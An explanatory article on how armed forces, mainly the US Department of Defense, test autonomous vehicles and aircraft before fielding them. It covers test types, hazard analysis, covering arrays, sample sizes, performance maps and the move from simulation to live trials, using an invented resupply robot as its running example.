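# How armed forces test autonomous systems before fielding them alongside soldiers

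## What these tests are and the terms they use

Armed forces test autonomous systems before fielding them so that a unit leader knows which jobs the unit can give a machine, when somebody must watch it, and when to leave it behind. An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts on some tasks without continuous human control. Examples include a ground vehicle that drives supplies along a road by itself and an aircraft that flies a surveillance patrol with no pilot at the controls.

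A single pass mark would not answer the leader's question, because the same vehicle may drive well on a clear road by day and badly on an unmarked track in the rain. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for testers to establish when a system performs effectively, when it is ineffective or unsafe, and when its performance remains uncertain. A leader can plan around a known weakness, but untested conditions are harder to plan for because it is easy to mistake an absence of bad results for evidence that the system works well.

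### Four kinds of trial

No single official name covers this work. Forces spread it over developmental tests, operational tests, experiments and training exercises, and a result from one of these often cannot stand in for a result from another. Most of the detailed public rules are American, and American practice divides the work roughly like this:

| Trial | Purpose | Who runs it | Decision it serves |
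|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental test | Show whether the system works as designed and what to fix | The manufacturer and government test engineers | Whether the design is ready for the next stage |
| Operational test | Show whether typical users can do their mission with it in realistic conditions | An independent test agency in each service | Whether to produce and field it |
| Experiment | Learn how a force might use it | Testers, developers and users together | What to develop, buy or try next |
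| Training exercise | Prepare a unit, with test data as a by-product | The command whose troops are training | Whether the unit is ready |

Developmental testing starts with components and works up to the whole machine. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), by a National Academies committee advising the Department of the Air Force (DAF), says that developmental testing of aircraft has traditionally focused on safety of flight and on checks against the technical specification and the contract. For the supply vehicle, the equivalent might be checking whether it brakes within the distance the contract specifies.

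In an operational test, ordinary troops use the system. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the test agency reports directly to the chief of its service, and the manufacturer's staff may take part only in the roles they would have on a real deployment. The second rule matters for autonomy because a company engineer who quietly restarts a stalled robot can hide a fault that a platoon would have to deal with in the field. The Department also defines operational effectiveness as a property of the unit equipped with the system, so a vehicle that drives faultlessly could still fall short if the platoon had to assign two soldiers to watch it.

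The Department of Defense distinguishes five types of operational test, and a report's type indicates how far readers can rely on its findings. An early operational assessment warns the programme manager of risks and may rely largely on documents and early test data. An operational assessment can use pre-production machines and supports an interim decision or an early, limited fielding. Initial operational testing uses production-representative equipment and trained operators under realistic combat conditions, and for major programmes it informs the decision on full-rate production. Follow-on testing covers later modifications, missions and threats. Programmes on the faster prototyping and fielding routes hold an operational demonstration, which the test agency must run like an initial operational test if the system will go straight into service.

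Experiments have looser rules. The Department of Defense treats them as a process of discovery, so their objectives begin "Explore the ..." and their success criteria may change along the way. They usually have no pass mark, and an experiment may count as a success if people learn something useful from it, even that the idea was a poor one. Commanders run exercises to train their troops. The Department of Defense tells its test agencies to collect as much data from exercises as they can, but initial operational testing must still cover whatever the exercises do not.

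The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses "fielding" to mean making a weapon available for operational use, as distinct from using it in tests, exercises or experiments. Soldiers may therefore work beside a robot long before it is fielded.

### Remote control, autonomy and artificial intelligence

Remote control, partial autonomy and autonomy differ in how much a person decides from moment to moment. Under remote control, an operator who is not on board steers the platform. Under partial autonomy, the machine handles some functions and a person handles the rest. An autonomous machine does the task by itself once someone starts it, though a supervisor may still watch.

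The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention. A weapon that meets the second definition is still autonomous if an operator can override it. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the supply vehicle or an unarmed surveillance aircraft.

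These labels fit individual tasks better than whole machines. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads but pulls over when it detects a construction crew ahead. It signals a control room, a remote operator steers it through the single open lane, and it then resumes driving itself. An aircraft might hold its patrol route unaided but wait for an operator's approval before leaving it. Testers say a human is "in the loop" when they must approve an action, "on the loop" when they monitor it and can step in, and "out of the loop" when nobody oversees it. One machine can switch among all three arrangements in an afternoon. Each handover needs its own trials, including some in which the operator fails to respond.

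Autonomy also differs from artificial intelligence (AI). Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one means of carrying out that task. The notional vehicle might interpret its camera images using machine learning, in which software derives patterns from example data. Its route planner might follow rules that programmers wrote by hand, and another component might combine the two outputs into steering and braking. An autonomous system need not use machine learning. An AI program that only advises a staff officer takes no physical action, and the Department leaves such aids out of its guidance on autonomous systems.

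The distinction determines what testers measure. They might measure the share of obstacles the camera software detects, then check whether the vehicle delivers its cargo on time and without hurting anyone. The Department of Defense compares this with an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test as a subsystem and then again in the flying aircraft. Good component scores help testers decide what to examine next, but they cannot show how the assembled machine will behave.

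### Why ordinary weapons testing falls short

When testers evaluate a crewed vehicle or a piloted aircraft, they measure the machine and rely on a trained operator to notice fog, a wreck across the road or an implausible gauge reading, and to adjust. When no operator is in continuous control, the machine has to detect and respond to these problems, so the test has to cover that ability too.

A common way to break the work down is the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, a model first developed for military decision-making. For the surveillance aircraft, observing means turning signals from cameras, radios and a satellite-navigation receiver into data. Orienting means fitting the data to a stored model of the world to find the aircraft's position and interpret what is below it. Deciding means choosing among possible moves within limits of fuel, time and computing power. Acting means turning,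 transmitting or marking a location. The sensors then register a changed scene, and the cycle repeats.

If an enemy feeds an aircraft's navigation receiver a false position, the aircraft can photograph the wrong valley even though its cameras work, its planner picks a sensible route from that false position, and its control surfaces respond correctly. The planner and flight controls might each have passed a separate test. The Department of Defense warns that noise, delay or miscalibration in one step can grow through the others, and that an integrated system can fail even when its components seem to work. Testers therefore need records from inside the loop as well as a record of the aircraft's flight path.

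Learned software adds a different difficulty because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that might stop whenever its vision software detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. That vehicle would score perfectly on a test course where stop signs were the only red objects.

In conventional testing, testers can often use physics to predict results they haven't measured. If they know how far a shell flies at two temperatures, they can usually estimate its range at a temperature in between. The Department of Defense points out that a learned component may have no underlying physical model from which to predict its output, so results at two test points are weaker evidence about its behavior between them. Testers can't try every combination of conditions either, because weather, terrain, traffic, friendly troops and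 enemy action can combine in what the Department estimates could be billions to trillions of ways. The National Academies' committee considered it certain that AI models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated.

Autonomous systems still differ from older equipment only in degree. Incomplete coverage is an old problem in testing, as the Department of Defense acknowledges, and large programs written by hand can also be nearly impossible to analyse in full. A vehicle that follows only written rules is probably easier to inspect than one that has learned from examples, but it can still meet a road that its programmers did not anticipate.

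Written requirements also cause problems, because a developmental test compares a system's behaviour with its specification. The Department of Defense describes engineers trying to specify a robot arm, with one requirement that it not touch objects and another that it grasp a tool, which is an object. Listing the objects to avoid does not help much, because the list will omit any new object that later appears in the workspace. A soldier would understand the intention, but designers have to spell it out for the software, and testers need the same detail to judge whether the arm did the right thing.

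Responsibility for safety also shifts from the driver to designers and testers. A driver's training and attention prevent an accident when a pedestrian is in the way, but the safety of a driverless vehicle depends on what designers built and testers checked, perhaps months earlier. Showing that no serious hazard remains is much harder than showing that a feature works. The Department of Defense notes that testers often have to run an autonomous system before anyone fully understands its risks. In surveys at a 2022 workshop on testing such systems, participants identified safety as the most critical challenge.

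A human supervisor replaces only part of what the driver provided. In missile defence, for instance, the Department of Defense notes that an operator may have too little time to respond to an incoming munition, or may blindly trust or distrust the system. A test that only confirms that a supervisor is present does not show that the supervisor can prevent an accident.

Autonomy that relies on learned software does not fit well into the usual sequence of tests. The National Academies' committee described two separate phases for aircraft. A design that passes developmental testing moves on to operational testing, and one that fails goes back to the engineers. A design that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing. This sequence suits a design that eventually stops changing, but learned software needs retraining as conditions change, and the retrained version may behave differently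 from the one that passed. The committee concluded in 2023 that the sharp division between the phases had served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years but failed for AI, and that the Air Force had not yet developed a standard, repeatable process for testing AI. The Department of Defense has since recommended testing in a continuous cycle, but it says that models and measures for human-machine teams, in which people and autonomous systems share a task and depend on each other's performance, are not yet mature.

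### Terms for reporting what a machine can do

The terms operating envelope, performance map, failure mode and calibrated trust are useful for turning test results into advice for a unit. The Department of Defense has no glossary entry for any of them, although its guidance refers to performance envelopes, failure modes and trust calibration. It helps if a test team defines the terms in its plan.

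The operating envelope is the range of tasks and conditions in which designers and testers expect the system to perform acceptably. The supply vehicle's envelope might be cargo delivery on American roads with full pavement markings. Unmarked tracks and British roads, where traffic keeps to the left, would lie outside it until somebody had tested the vehicle there.

A performance map is a table of success and failure rates by task and condition, with the uncertainty of each rate. In an invented example, an autonomous vehicle completes 46 of 50 deliveries by day on marked roads, or 92 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 81 to 97. At night on unmarked tracks it completes 11 of 20, or 55 per cent, with an interval of about 34 to 74. Nobody has tested it in snow, so the map should include a row for snow and leave it blank.

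A failure mode is a specific way a system goes wrong, together with the conditions that cause it. An example is "the aircraft drifts off its patrol line when jamming blocks satellite navigation," which gives a leader something to act on, unlike "navigation unreliable." The Department of Defense includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure in weapon systems, along with software errors, jamming and decoys.

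Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its performance at a task justifies. The Department of Defense distinguishes trust, which varies from person to person, from trustworthiness, which testers can measure more objectively in the system. Calibration matches a person's trust to the system's trustworthiness. A soldier with calibrated trust in the supply vehicle would let it drive the clear road alone and take over at the roadworks. Sending it through the roadworks unattended would be trusting it too much, while steering it by hand down an empty road would occupy a soldier unnecessarily.

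## Choosing the tasks, the conditions and the number of trials

Before filling in a performance map, the test team has to choose the map's rows, decide what counts as a success and work out how many trials it can run. These choices limit what the results can show, however carefully the team conducts the trials.

An invented resupply robot can serve as an example. It is a four-wheeled vehicle that carries up to 200 kilograms of water, rations and ammunition along three kilometres of track from a supply point to a platoon, and then drives back. It steers by camera and satellite navigation. A handler, a soldier who directs the robot and has learned when it is likely to make mistakes, monitors it on a tablet and can stop it or take over the steering.

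### Turning the mission into tasks

A mission such as resupplying a platoon is too big to score as a single task. The Department of Defense recommends breaking down both the mission and the machine. The robot's mission might be split into leaving the supply point, following the track, dealing with people and vehicles in the way, finding the drop point, waiting while soldiers unload, and driving back. The machine is split into sensors, perception software, planning and control. If the robot hits a crate, the list of tasks shows which one went wrong, and records from each part of the machine help engineers tell whether the perception software failed to detect the crate or the planning software failed to account for it.

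Testers also need to list behaviours, because how the robot does a task can matter as much as the result. For example, a robot might arrive on time but force an ambulance off the track, which is worse than arriving late. The Department notes that expected behaviours, such as keeping clear of allies and bystanders, may add requirements that were not in the original document.

That document might contain a sentence like "the robot shall navigate safely in all weathers and avoid obstacles." Nobody can score a run against it without knowing whether "all weathers" includes a blizzard or whether tall grass is an obstacle. According to the Department, systems engineers with no background in autonomy tend to make this worse. Some specify the behaviour in so much detail that they leave the autonomy designer nothing to decide and introduce contradictions like the one in the robot-arm example. Others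 remove everything about behaviour as untestable and keep only a general aim, which doesn't give the designer or the tester enough to work with.

The Department's alternative is to define which decisions the machine must make, what information it needs, how to judge its decisions, and in what conditions it must make them. For the robot's obstacle avoidance, the decision is whether to stop, steer round the obstacle or call the handler. It needs the position and movement of anything on the track ahead. A good decision might keep the robot at least two metres from any person and get it moving again within a minute of the way clearing. The conditions are those in which the platoon expects to use the robot.

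Requirements can also include human habits that a machine doesn't need. A rule that the vehicle must turn round before driving back makes sense for a truck, but a robot with cameras at both ends could reverse. The Department advises stating what the machine must achieve and leaving the method open, unless the method matters.

A requirement can be measurable and still be impractical to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore calls for requirements that are testable in principle and that a viable test programme could evaluate. A success rate of 99.99 per cent is easy to define, but showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 consecutive deliveries without a failure. Testers who see a draft requirement early can point this out in time to change it.

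### Listing conditions and setting the pass mark

A team working through the Department of Defense's groups of conditions, from weather and terrain to enemy action, could easily list forty conditions for the robot. It then has to cut the list to those that could plausibly change the robot's behaviour, that the platoon will meet, and that testers can vary or at least wait for. The team still needs to record the rest on every run so that if tyre wear, for example, turns out to matter, it can check which runs used the old tyres.

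Suppose the team keeps six conditions at three levels each:

- light: day, dusk or night
- air: clear, rain or dust
- surface: gravel, grass or sand
- slope: flat, gentle or steep
- load: a quarter, half or full
- satellite navigation: good, weak or jammed

The levels of each condition should be defined with numbers. "Dust" might mean visibility below 50 metres, for instance, and "steep" a slope of 15 degrees. Otherwise, two crews will record the same afternoon differently. "Weather" is too broad to be much use as a condition, because rain and dust may affect a camera in quite different ways. Recording humidity to the nearest per cent is almost certainly too detailed.

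The team should also define success before the first run. For the robot, a delivery succeeds if it reaches the drop point within 45 minutes, stops within 10 metres of the marker, touches nothing on the way and needs no help from the handler. The last condition prevents an attentive handler's help from masking the robot's failures. The team should also state in the plan what makes a run void, such as a range officer halting it because a civilian aircraft has strayed overhead, and who decides whether a run is void.

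The pass mark is a separate choice, set here at a success rate of at least 90 per cent, shown with 90 per cent confidence, in each condition where the platoon intends to use the robot. The Department advises setting requirements at the minimum capability the mission needs and suggests benchmarks based on how well people do the same task. If truck crews succeed 95 per cent of the time on the same track, a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time might still be worth having because it exposes nobody to fire, but the commander should know that it delivers less reliably.

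### Finding the hazards before ranking them

Delivery rates are a poor guide to rare accidents, so the team also needs a way to work out how the robot could hurt someone. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. It recognizes that an accident can happen even when every part works, because a controller gave a command that was wrong for the situation. Leveson and Thomas set out the method's four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), which the Department of Defense follows.

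The analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that lead to them and the constraints that would prevent those hazards. For the robot, one loss is an injured soldier, the hazard is that the robot moves too close to a person, and the constraint is that it must stay at least two metres away. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between people and components. The handler commands the autonomy software, which commands the motors and brakes. Cameras and wheel sensors send data back to the software and the tablet.

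Next they take each command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA uses four categories, which might come out like this for the command to brake:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example for the resupply robot |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | A soldier steps onto the track and the robot keeps moving |
| The software gives it in the wrong situation | The robot brakes for a drifting dust cloud and sits in the open under enemy observation |
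| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The robot brakes after it has used up its stopping distance |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The robot releases its brakes on a steep slope while soldiers unload behind it |

Finally, they look for causes. Dust may scatter the headlight beam so that the camera software loses a person's outline, or the handler may have just touched the steering control, so that the software leaves the braking to the handler while the handler expects the robot to brake. Nothing has broken in the second case, so testing the brakes or the camera alone would not reveal the problem. Each cause suggests a trial: a dummy on the track in dust at night, and a set of handovers in which a dummy appears just as control changes hands.

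There is some evidence that STPA finds problems other reviews miss. The Department cites a case that Bowers and Thomas published in 2023, in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but had not yet flown its tests. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. For example, some procedures for handing control between the human and the autonomy were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might itself have been unsafe. A fresh team using another method might also have found some of these issues, so the case is better evidence that the earlier reviews missed problems than that STPA is the best way to find them.

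The Department of Defense warns that the quality of an STPA varies widely with the skill of the analysts. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities or severities, so the team has to rank the hazards separately. A sensible ranking for the robot would weigh how bad the outcome is, how often the mission creates the situation and how little anyone knows about the robot's behaviour in it. Hitting a soldier in dust ranks high on all three. Late delivery matters less, and testers can record it on every run without extra effort. For operational tests, the Department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) makes this sort of ranking part of planning, with risk assessments informing the scope of the test.

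### Why changing one condition at a time is a poor plan

Six conditions with three levels each make 3⁶, or 729, combinations. At four deliveries a day, running each combination once would take about half a year, and one run is too few to estimate a combination's success rate well.

One shortcut is to start from an easy baseline and change one condition at a time, which takes 13 runs (the baseline, plus two changes for each of six conditions). The robot then never faces two difficulties together, so the plan can't detect what statisticians call an interaction, where the combined effect of two conditions differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose testers measure how far short of a dummy the robot stops. It stops 4.0 metres short by day in clear air, 3.6 metres short with dust alone and 3.5 metres short with darkness alone. Adding the separate losses gives an expected distance of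 3.1 metres at night in dust. The actual figure might be 1.1 metres, because headlights and dust together blind the camera in a way that neither does alone.

A designed experiment changes several conditions together, in a pattern that lets analysts separate their effects. In the braking example, it would include the fourth combination, night with dust, and repeat all four. The Department of Defense requires its testers to use such techniques. Testers should shuffle the order of runs where they can, because otherwise a battery that weakens through the day could be mistaken for an effect of darkness. Where they can't, as with rain, the analysis should account for the order of the runs. Testers should also record distances and times as well as pass or fail, since a robot that stops 10 centimetres short and one that stops 4 metres short both pass but are not equally safe.

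The Department also recommends testing in rounds and using the results of each round to choose the next runs. It reasons that a test produces little useful evidence if everyone already knows whether the robot will succeed or fail. If the robot never has trouble on grass, for example, later rounds can focus on dust. Because this approach deliberately overrepresents difficult conditions, the overall success rate no longer estimates what a platoon would see. Analysts have to keep rates separate by condition or weight them by how often the platoon meets each one.

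### Covering every pair of conditions

Combinatorial testing is a separate approach that aims to find faults in as few runs as possible. One or two particular settings seem to be enough to trigger most software and hardware faults, so a set of runs that includes every pair of settings should expose many of them. The robot's test conditions form 15 pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, which makes 135 pairs of settings to cover. Each delivery covers 15 of them.

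Mathematicians call such a set a covering array. Kokkala, Meagher, Naserasr and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, give 12 as the smallest possible number of runs for six conditions at three levels. Here is one 12-run set for the robot:

| Run | Light | Air | Surface | Slope | Load | Satellite navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Grass | Flat | Quarter | Weak |
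| 2 | Dusk | Clear | Gravel | Gentle | Quarter | Good |
| 3 | Day | Rain | Gravel | Flat | Half | Good |
| 4 | Dusk | Rain | Sand | Steep | Half | Weak |
| 5 | Night | Rain | Grass | Gentle | Full | Weak |
| 6 | Dusk | Dust | Grass | Gentle | Half | Jammed |
| 7 | Night | Dust | Gravel | Steep | Quarter | Jammed |
| 8 | Day | Dust | Sand | Steep | Full | Good |
| 9 | Night | Clear | Sand | Flat | Full | Jammed |
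| 10 | Day | Rain | Sand | Gentle | Quarter | Jammed |
| 11 | Night | Clear | Grass | Steep | Half | Good |
| 12 | Dusk | Dust | Gravel | Flat | Full | Weak |

Any two columns together contain all nine combinations of their levels. The plan that changed one condition at a time took 13 runs and covered only 75 of the 135 pairs of levels.

Testers rarely need to build these tables by hand. The *Covering Array Library* (2016), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplies ready-made arrays for problems in which every condition has the same number of levels. These arrays are not always the shortest possible. Grömping, in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*, notes that some are substantially larger than the best known, and NIST gives a nine-run example for a problem that needs only eight. A few extra runs do no harm if the team has the resources to run them. Pairs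 of conditions that cannot occur together need more attention. If the surfaces had included deep mud, no one could have tested it with thick dust, and the team would have had to rebuild the table around that gap, because deleting the row would also lose the other pairs in it.

The same count works on runs already completed. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some share of the combinations, even if nobody planned it that way. A test team that receives the manufacturer's log of 200 deliveries can therefore check which pairs are missing, perhaps because all 200 took place in clear air, before it accepts the log as evidence.

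Pairwise coverage can miss faults that need three particular settings at once. For example, run 7 is the only run at night in dust, and the robot carries a quarter load, so the test would miss a fault that occurs only at night, in dust and with a full load. The table has 540 possible combinations of three settings, and 12 runs can cover at most 240 of them. Covering them all would take at least 27 runs, because three conditions with three levels each make 27 combinations, and each run tests only one of these.

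The other limit is that these designs can miss intermittent faults. JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays*, a manual for statistical software, describes them as detecting an interaction when every test that includes it fails. Many software bugs cause failures that consistently, but a robot's faults in a dust cloud may not. If the robot fails one time in four at night in dust, it will pass run 7 three times in four, and the team will record no failure. One successful run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The 12 runs are a quick way to find consistent faults and choose what to test further, but they are nearly useless for estimating a success rate in any one condition. A deliberate search for failures would also include tests outside any fixed table.

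### How many runs support a claim

To estimate a rate, testers have to repeat runs in the same condition. The simplest calculation assumes that every run succeeds. If the robot's true success rate is R, the chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times. A robot that falls short of the claim should have only a small chance of producing such a streak. Setting that chance at one minus the confidence C, so that Rⁿ = 1 − C, and solving for n gives:

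n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and testers round the answer up. To claim 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence, they need 22 runs without a failure. They need 59 to claim 95 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, and 299 to claim 99 per cent reliability at the same confidence.

Nobody can demonstrate reliability everywhere, because twenty-two runs in each of the robot's 729 combinations would come to 16,038 deliveries. The team has to concentrate its repeat runs on the few conditions that matter most to the platoon or rank highest in the hazard analysis, and test the rest only a few times or not at all.

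The formula makes three assumptions that field trials often violate. First, the runs must be independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect or predict the next. If the robot drives the same track 22 times on one dry afternoon, with the same shadows and the same parked truck, the 22 runs may provide little more evidence than one. Spreading them over several days, routes and individual robots helps. Second, the software must stay fixed. If engineers install a patch after run 15, the streak covers two versions of the software, and the earlier runs count only if someone can show that the patch could not have affected their results. Third, the test conditions must represent those in the claim, so 22 clean runs over gravel support a claim only about driving on gravel.

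The number of runs must also be fixed in advance. Any robot that sometimes succeeds will eventually produce 22 clean runs in a row if testers keep going. One with a true success rate of exactly 90 per cent would need about 92 runs on average. A team that restarts the count after every failure and reports only the final streak therefore hasn't shown that the robot is reliable.

Zero-failure tests also reject many good robots. A robot with a true success rate of 95 per cent, above the 90 per cent pass mark, has only a 32 per cent chance of completing 22 runs without a failure. If one failure is allowed, the test needs 38 runs, and the same robot's chance of passing rises to about 43 per cent. Longer tests that allow more failures are better at separating good robots from bad ones, so a programme limited to 22 runs should expect to reject some good robots.

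A robot that hits somebody once in 1,000 deliveries on average has a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 deliveries without hitting anyone. Testers can't afford enough ordinary deliveries to measure the risk of such rare accidents, so most of the evidence has to come from the hazard analysis and from trials that deliberately stage the dangerous encounter.

Testers can reduce the number of new runs they need by using older evidence. The Department of Defense recommends Bayesian statistics, which start with an estimate of the success rate from earlier tests and update it with each new result. This works if the earlier tests used similar software in similar conditions. If they didn't, the older results can make the new estimate too high, and a reader who sees only the final figure may not notice. A careful report gives the result with and without the older evidence.

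### Keeping test data away from the developer

A robot can also do well because it has effectively seen the test before. Its camera software learned to recognise people from example images, and if the same images turn up in the test, a good score may reflect memory. For operational tests, the Department of Defense separates the data into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Does the developer have it? |
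|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Yes |
| Validation | Developers use it to check learning and adjust settings | Yes |
| Test | Developers and testers assess the trained model on it | Yes, both sides share it |
| Independent test | Testers judge operational performance on new examples | No |

The names of the data sets are easy to confuse. A good score "on the test set" may come from data that the developer held all along, so anyone reading a manufacturer's results should ask which set was used.

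The independent set must have no instance in common with the other three. The Department also wants it to represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and mix familiar kinds of example with new ones. For the robot, the set might include soldiers in the training set's uniforms on a familiar sort of track, as well as soldiers in snow smocks, a casualty on a stretcher and images taken through a muddy lens. The test agency must hold back this data, working with a trusted agent whom the programme appoints. The set should grow over time to cover more of what the system will encounter.

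The programme manager must give testers the training data and technical details of the model, because testers can't tell whether an example is new without knowing what the developer used. The Department suggests judging a test partly by how far its data differ from the training data, and partly by whether it includes the combinations of features found in the real environment. For example, if the platoon will meet crouching soldiers in dust, separate pictures of crouching soldiers and of dust are a weak substitute for pictures of both together.

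A rule against sharing instances between development and test data is not enough, because neighbouring frames from one video count as different instances but look almost the same. It is safer to divide the data by drive, place and date, so that all the footage from one outing goes into one set. The same applies to physical trials. If the manufacturer tuned the robot on the range's north track for six months, the operational test should use a different track. Once engineers have studied and fixed the failures from that test, the second track has also become development data, and testers need a new one.

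The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test methods for it mature. The rules would therefore normally cover the robot's camera software but not a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. For that policy, the test team would have to work out its own way to keep training separate from testing.

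### Building the map

Suppose the robot completes the 12-run set without a failure. The team then has time for 50 repeat deliveries, all with a full load on the gravel track, on a gentle slope with good satellite navigation. It chooses two conditions that matter to the platoon and fixes the number of runs in each beforehand. The results might look like this:

| Condition | Successes | Rate | Exact 95 per cent interval |
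|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear air | 30 of 30 | 100% | 88.4% to 100% |
| Night, dust | 15 of 20 | 75% | 50.9% to 91.3% |
| Day, dust | No repeat runs | | |
| Night, clear air | No repeat runs | | |
| All repeat runs together | 45 of 50 | 90% | 78.2% to 96.7% |

The intervals use the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method, which works directly from the probability of each possible number of successes. For the night runs, the lower limit is the success rate at which 15 or more successes in 20 would happen 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which 15 or fewer would happen 2.5 per cent of the time. With 30 successes in 30, the lower limit is 0.884, because 0.884 raised to the 30th power is 0.025. Exact intervals are slightly wider than those from common approximations, so a report should name its method.

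The robot has met the pass mark by day in clear air, since it needed 22 clean runs and completed 30. Those runs also support a claim of at least 90 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, which requires 29. The lower limit in the table is 88.4 per cent because the two-sided interval leaves 2.5 per cent of the risk at each end, whereas the sample-size formula puts the full 5 per cent at the lower end, the one that concerns a commander. Either convention is acceptable if it is named in the plan in advance.

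The robot has not met the pass mark at night in dust. The strongest claim at 95 per cent confidence is that it succeeds at least 54 per cent of the time. The test did not prove that the rate is below 90 per cent, because the confidence interval just includes 90. A robot with a 90 per cent success rate would fail five or more times in 20 about 4 per cent of the time, so that rate is an unlikely but possible explanation for the result. A leader would still be unwise to rely on the robot to carry the platoon's only water in those conditions.

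The difference between the conditions is unlikely to be luck. If light and dust made no difference, all five failures would have fallen among the 20 night runs only about 0.7 per cent of the time. But the map cannot show whether darkness, dust or the two together caused the failures, because the team changed both at once. The braking measurements suggest it was the combination, although braking is only one of the robot's behaviours. The next runs should fill the two blank rows. Until then, the team should tell the platoon that the robot is dependable on this track by day in clear air, unreliable at night in dust, and largely untested by day in dust or at night in clear air.

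### Errors that make the map misleading

Averaging over conditions is the most common of these errors and the easiest to make. A summary slide could accurately report the 90 per cent success rate in the table's bottom row, but that figure describes neither condition and depends on how the team happened to divide its 50 runs between them. On these figures, a platoon that gets a tenth of its deliveries at night in dust and the rest by day in clear air should expect about 97 or 98 per cent to succeed. If four-fifths come at night in dust, it should expect about 80 per cent. If decision-makers insist on one number, the team should weight the rates by the platoon's expected use and print the separate rows beside the result.

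Splitting results too finely causes the opposite problem. If a team divides 50 runs by light, dust, weekday and handler, some group will look bad by chance. The comparison of day with night in dust is stronger evidence because the team chose it beforehand. A pattern noticed afterwards is a good reason for more runs, but the team should not also use the runs that suggested it to confirm it.

Easy trials can inflate a score without anybody falsifying a result. If the team adds 50 more deliveries by day in clear air and all succeed, the overall success rate rises from 90 to 95 per cent, although the robot has not improved and the night row is still 15 of 20. This can happen unintentionally, because ranges are open and crews are available on clear days, while range officers cancel runs on dusty nights. The team should therefore keep planned runs that did not happen on the map as blanks, with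 the reason for each.

Changing the pass mark afterwards is harder to spot. Suppose three of the five night failures were deliveries that arrived after 50 minutes, and the programme office argues that an hour would have been soon enough. The new limit raises the robot's night score from 15 of 20 to 18 of 20, or 90 per cent. The office may be right about the hour, but it picked the limit after seeing which one would help. The exact confidence interval for 18 of 20 also runs from 68 to 99 per cent, so the result still falls well short of the demonstration the plan required. Voiding awkward runs has the same effect as changing the limit, so the plan needs its rule on void runs before anyone knows the results. If the original limit was a mistake, the team should report the original score, explain the change and test the new limit on new runs.

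## Moving from simulation to live trials

A performance map requires live runs, but an untried robot may be too dangerous to run near people. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) call this the "trust gap": testers hesitate to test such systems widely because they have not yet tested them enough to trust them. They propose starting on a computer, where a crash does no damage, and adding real parts in stages. They write about spacecraft, but armed forces can follow much the same order on land or in the air: software simulation, real hardware fed simulated inputs, a surrogate vehicle, live trials with a safety operator, and live trials without one.

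### What each stage can show

In a software simulation, the resupply robot's driving software controls a modelled vehicle on a modelled track. The simulator sends the software a camera image, the software steers or brakes, and the simulator calculates the robot's new position and sends the next image. If each delivery takes 45 minutes, 200 computers running the simulation at ten times real speed could repeat each of the robot's 729 combinations of conditions 100 times in a little over a day. Testers can also simulate encounters that would be too dangerous to stage on a real track, such as a soldier falling in front of the wheels. Hobbs and colleagues first search widely for failures with a simple, fast model, then use a more detailed one to reveal effects such as a motor reaching its limit.

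A simulation can't show the effect of anything its developers left out. If the modelled dust dims the picture but doesn't scatter the headlights, the robot may brake correctly in the simulator but hit a dummy on the range. The Department of Defense calls such differences between simulation and reality the "reality gap". It also warns that some autonomy software works properly only in real time, so running the simulator faster can make the results less realistic.

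The team then moves the software to the robot's own computer and connects the real motors, brakes and sensors, while a simulator still supplies the surroundings. This can expose delays that didn't appear on a powerful office computer. If detecting a person takes a quarter of a second longer, a robot moving at 4 metres per second travels another metre before it brakes. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the simulator has to respond to what the software does. Traditional tests often replay recorded data, but a recording shows the same scene whether the robot turns left or right, so it can't show what a bad decision leads to. Even a responsive simulator won't show whether the tyres grip wet grass.

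A surrogate is a cheaper or better-understood vehicle that carries the same autonomy software. For the resupply robot, this might be a quad bike fitted with the robot's cameras and computer. For aircraft, the Department of Defense suggests testing the software first in simulated physics, then on a small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then on a modified fighter, and finally on the intended aircraft. Because engineers already know how the surrogate handles, they can more easily tell a software fault from a vehicle fault. But a quad bike's brakes and camera height differ from the robot's, and a small surrogate may not have room for the full computer.

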